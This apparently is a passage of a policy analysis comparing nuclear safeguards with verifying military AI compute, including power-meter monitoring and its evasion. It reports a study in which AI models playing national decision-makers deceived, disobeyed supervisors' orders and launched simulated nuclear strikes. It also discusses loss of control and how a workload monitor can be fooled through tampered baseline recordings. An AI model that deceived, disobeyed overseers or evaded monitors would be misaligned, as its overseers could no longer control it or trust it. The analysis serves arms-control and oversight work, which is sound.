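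Inspectors therefore have to accept any total that an honest run could have produced. A cheating operator can do the declared job as efficiently as possible and spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations = energy left over ÷ lowest energy cost per hidden operation.

Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. The operator completes it with 80 and has 20 left for hidden operations. If each of these uses half as much energy as a declared operation, the 20 megawatt-hours are enough for half as many operations as the declared job required.

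The table gives the results as shares of the chips' peak capacity. The last column applies those shares to the hypothetical state's 100,000 military chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second.

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they could miss | Time for a hidden run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter, in the theoretical worst case | 116% | 10 days |
| A power meter, against a schedule designed to match the expected energy use | At least 41% | 28 days or less |
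| A power meter and the strictest extra conditions | 5.9% | 196 days |

The worst case exceeds 100 percent because the hidden job can use a number format that the chip processes faster. Even 5.9 percent is imprecise by nuclear standards. The measurement error in the earlier plutonium plant example was 1 kg in about 210 kg, or 0.5 percent. Under the strictest conditions, inspectors can also rerun the declared work, which armed forces would be especially reluctant to allow.

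### A data centre can change its work within the hour

An Indian power reactor running in weapons mode would take about two weeks to make 8 kg of plutonium. Workers would then have to remove the fuel, let it cool and extract the plutonium chemically. These delays help explain why the IAEA can aim to detect a diversion of irradiated plutonium within three months.

A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within an hour, and back just as quickly, using the same chips and cables. The only delay that helps inspectors is the length of the training run, which depends on how many chips the state can use. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, so a monthly visit might come just after it ended.

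Fast switching also makes a separation plan less stable. Once India had assigned a reactor to the civilian side, using it for weapons would have required faster refuelling and much more uranium, and inspectors would have noticed both. A state could reassign a civilian cluster to military work with a software command. A plan for data centres would therefore need physical barriers between clusters, or instruments that record what the chips do between inspections.

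### Copying a model leaves the accounts unchanged

Nuclear material accounting can detect a loss because removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there. A trained model is a file that can be copied without removing anything, so the same accounting would show no loss. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 11 minutes.

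Copying models weakens any arrangement that relies on a boundary between civilian and military chips. Suppose a company trains a model with approval at an inspected site, and the armed forces then copy it to an exempt cluster of 2,900 chips. Training such a model from scratch on that cluster would have taken nearly three years. Adapting the copy with military data could take a small fraction of that computing. A limit on the number of exempt chips would restrict what the armed forces could train themselves, but they could still run and adapt models that others had trained.

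Public release makes the boundary even less useful. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a Foreign Affairs essay arguing that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to publicly releasing a capability that many people can use and improve. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that companies also have a commercial reason to spread their models. Plutonium differs because a company that owns it cannot sell copies of it.

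A recording device could help inspectors check that models stay in the data centres where they are supposed to remain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for one that would capture all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. The device would miss a portable drive that an employee carried out of the building, so inspectors would also need controls at the doors.

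### The amount of compute that matters keeps falling

The IAEA has a stable definition of a significant quantity because the physics of a bomb does not change. Critics can argue, as Moore does, that 8 kg of plutonium is too high, but the right number will not be much lower next year. For AI, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time needed after n years is

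T(n) = T(0) ÷ 6ⁿ.

The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations today and assumes the chips stay the same.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Largest pool that would need a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 7,900 chips |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 1,300 chips |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | 220 chips |

A ceiling of 7,900 exempt chips might be cautious when governments sign an agreement, but two years later those chips could train the same model in about ten days. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would also weaken over time. After one year, a state could, without approval, use a run just below 10^26 operations to train a model that would previously have taken nearly 6 × 10^26.

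Negotiators could lower the compute limits on a schedule to keep a particular capability under control, but they would also face pressure to raise them so that regulators do not have to examine ordinary models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for general-purpose models from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and notes how quickly the largest training runs have grown. The IAEA does not have to choose between these two aims when it sets an amount of plutonium.

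How much the decline matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to prevent anyone from building a model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to keep lowering the limit. If they mainly want to stop a rival from secretly moving ahead, the decline does less damage, because everyone who knows about the better methods can benefit from them. But a secret military programme might find a better method and not share it.

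Compute is also only one of the inputs that determine an AI model's ability. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes in a paper for a February 2026 roundtable, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), that data quality, training methods and system design also matter considerably. Two exempt pools of compute of the same size could therefore produce models of very different ability, whereas two equal stocks of weapon-grade plutonium are much closer to equivalent.

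### AI has no agreed classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could give five states special treatment because it classified countries by an event outsiders could observe, a nuclear explosion before 1967. The other parties accepted inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament.

AI has no event comparable to a nuclear test, because its strategic value rises gradually with performance. Negotiators could define an "AI state" by its number of chips, but any threshold would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It would also give countries just below it a strong reason to build more chips before the treaty took effect.

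Without agreed classes of states, every government could claim a military exemption, as governments can under the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. There would be no equivalent of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors could not reach a conclusion about all the compute in any country. If only the United States and China received an exemption, other countries could object to the inequality, and there would be no promise of disarmament to make it easier to accept.

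One proposal, "Chips for Peace", does try to create a bargain. As Hatz (2025) describes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that do not join. Hatz notes the risk that a club of advanced countries would deepen global inequality, a common criticism of the nuclear system as well. Sharing benefits might attract smaller countries, but it gives the United States and China little reason to open their military clusters to each other.

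The two largest powers may not yet be ready for such a bargain. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in stopping their spread. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because it expected the plan to preserve the American lead. China could have the same objection to an AI agreement that froze today's distribution of chips.

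States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas companies own most AI compute. This makes it harder to classify compute as civil or military, but the companies' billing records provide evidence from outside the armed forces.

### Some risks could begin inside the exempt programme

All five nuclear-weapon states had tested their weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so other governments knew the arsenals existed when they agreed to leave them outside safeguards. They tolerated a known danger to keep more countries from acquiring the same weapons.

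An exemption for military AI could cover dangers that nobody has seen yet. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. If a military laboratory trained such a system, the exemption would have kept inspectors away from where they were most needed. The harm might not be limited to the state's enemies, because the government that built the system could lose control of it.

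According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, researchers put twelve AI models in the role of national decision-makers and saw catastrophic actions and deception that nobody had instructed. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These were role-playing tests of general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about how a carefully built military system would behave, but they suggest that a government could be surprised by its own model.

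The state would have its own strong reasons to avoid losing control of its models, and might test them more strictly than any inspector would. Other countries could not check that it had done so, and competition could push it to take less care. Other countries might not even know that a model existed, because a training run releases nothing like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test. American aircraft detected such particles after the first Soviet test in 1949, though officials still argued about what they meant.

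Inspectors also could not use physical measurements to tell a military model from a civilian one. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. By contrast, Help Net Security points out that a model's files give no outward sign of whether it will obey an order. Inspectors would have to test the model itself, but the armed forces would want to keep its abilities secret.

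### Checking a civilian programme and verifying limits between rivals

Nuclear verification has two purposes, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises people who write about AI for often treating them as interchangeable. The IAEA works within a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while in arms control, states check that their rivals are keeping agreed limits on weapons or tests.

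The distinction explains why a military exemption can make sense in one kind of agreement and ruin another. In France or India, inspectors check whether material on the civilian side has stayed there, which they can do without seeing the military side. A treaty that limits missiles is about military equipment, so it would fail if it exempted the armed forces. If the United States and China agreed to cap large training runs because each feared the other's military AI, a military exemption would ruin their agreement too, so voluntary offers would be a poor model for it.

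There is no single nuclear template for a treaty between rivals. Panda and McKeon contrast the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was extremely intrusive, with the global network that monitors for nuclear tests from a distance. They also think political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI.

In the 1963 test-ban negotiations, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Scientists could not resolve the dispute, because each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The parties could not agree on how to verify underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection, so the treaty left them out and underground testing continued.

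Daley considers a less ambitious deal for AI, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, but remain free to carry them out. Both might want warning of the other's runs if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to take part. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and Daley warns that an AI race may offer no comparable basis.

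Better instruments can also make bargaining harder. Daley argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that improved AI analysis makes violations easier to detect but also lets a rival infer more from the same data. An electricity reading that seems harmless when a treaty is signed might later reveal how heavily an intelligence agency uses its models. Nuclear information barriers addressed a narrower problem, because negotiators knew which properties of a warhead they had to hide.

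### Critics and defenders of the analogy

Some critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) made that case early. AI Frontiers gives a fuller version, based on three differences:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
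- A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smuggling has already undermined controls on them and China could eventually learn to make the best ones.
- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one transforms its position, while the benefits of AI increase by degrees.

AI Frontiers concludes that effort put into an "IAEA for AI" would be better directed to standards and existing institutions. One of its preferred models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which does not cover military aircraft, so switching to that model would not settle what to do about compute held by armed forces.

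Hatz defends the comparison after reviewing 43 works that use it. She accepts many of the differences but finds that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. The analogy gives researchers concepts for describing competition between states, helps them identify successful nuclear policies that would not work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also uses the history of nuclear competition to warn that an unrestrained race could speed the spread of unsafe AI.

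More than 60 specialists at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that anyone could create a complete AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, but found the comparison informative. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, October 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

The critics argue persuasively against copying nuclear institutions. Their case against studying particular rules is weaker, because the lessons often do not depend on what inspectors are counting. India's hub rule, for example, would cause the same problem at a shared data centre. But any measure that relies on a fixed quantity, slow conversion or a physical record would need a substitute for AI.

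### What workload checks could repair

Researchers have begun testing instruments that could supply the missing record. A workload check is meant to identify the kind of job a chip is running without reading its code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on AI models that were new to it. It was less reliable when the operator disguised the training, though an additional test recovered much of the loss.

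*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested another approach on the same type of chip. Inspectors first record the current while the chip does its declared work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling those recordings, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

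Checking a cluster's activity against recordings of permitted jobs could suit an exemption for a stated purpose. If a military cluster were allowed only to analyse satellite images, inspectors would need recordings of a few kinds of job, and any other work would stand out. An alarm would not prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may have an innocent cause. If a cluster ran hundreds of changing secret jobs, inspectors would need many more recordings, and the armed forces would have to explain many more alarms.

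The recordings are also a weak point, because if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making them, the monitor may learn to classify training as permitted and raise no alarm later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with jobs they know to be training. At a secret site, they would have to confirm, without seeing the software, that no training was taking place. The designers of information barriers for plutonium faced a similar problem, because inspectors had to trust samples that the host supplied.

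| Difference from nuclear material | What hardware checks could do | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No record of past work | Record the current continuously and compare it with declared jobs | Tested on single chips |
| Fast switching | Raise an alarm soon after the work changes | Tested on single chips |
| Copied models | Record traffic leaving the data centre | Schematic design |
| Falling compute requirements | Enforce a new limit, but not choose it | Depends on negotiators |
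| No agreed classes of state | Nothing | Depends on negotiators |
| Loss of control in an exempt programme | Reveal undeclared training if the state allows monitoring, but not show whether a model is safe | No accepted test of a model's future behaviour |

The successful tests are still far from a working inspection system. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands at once, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

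*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, though better tools could let the data centres restart.

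Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nobody has built a working prototype, though space on the chip does not seem to be the obstacle, since one proposed design would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Such features would be easier to require while chip-making is concentrated in a few companies, but that concentration may not last.

Falling compute requirements make the delay more serious. If secure meters took five years to deploy and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^22. A hundred of today's chips could train it in under four days. Progress may well be slower, but even a threefold yearly gain would cut the requirement by a factor of 243 over those five years.
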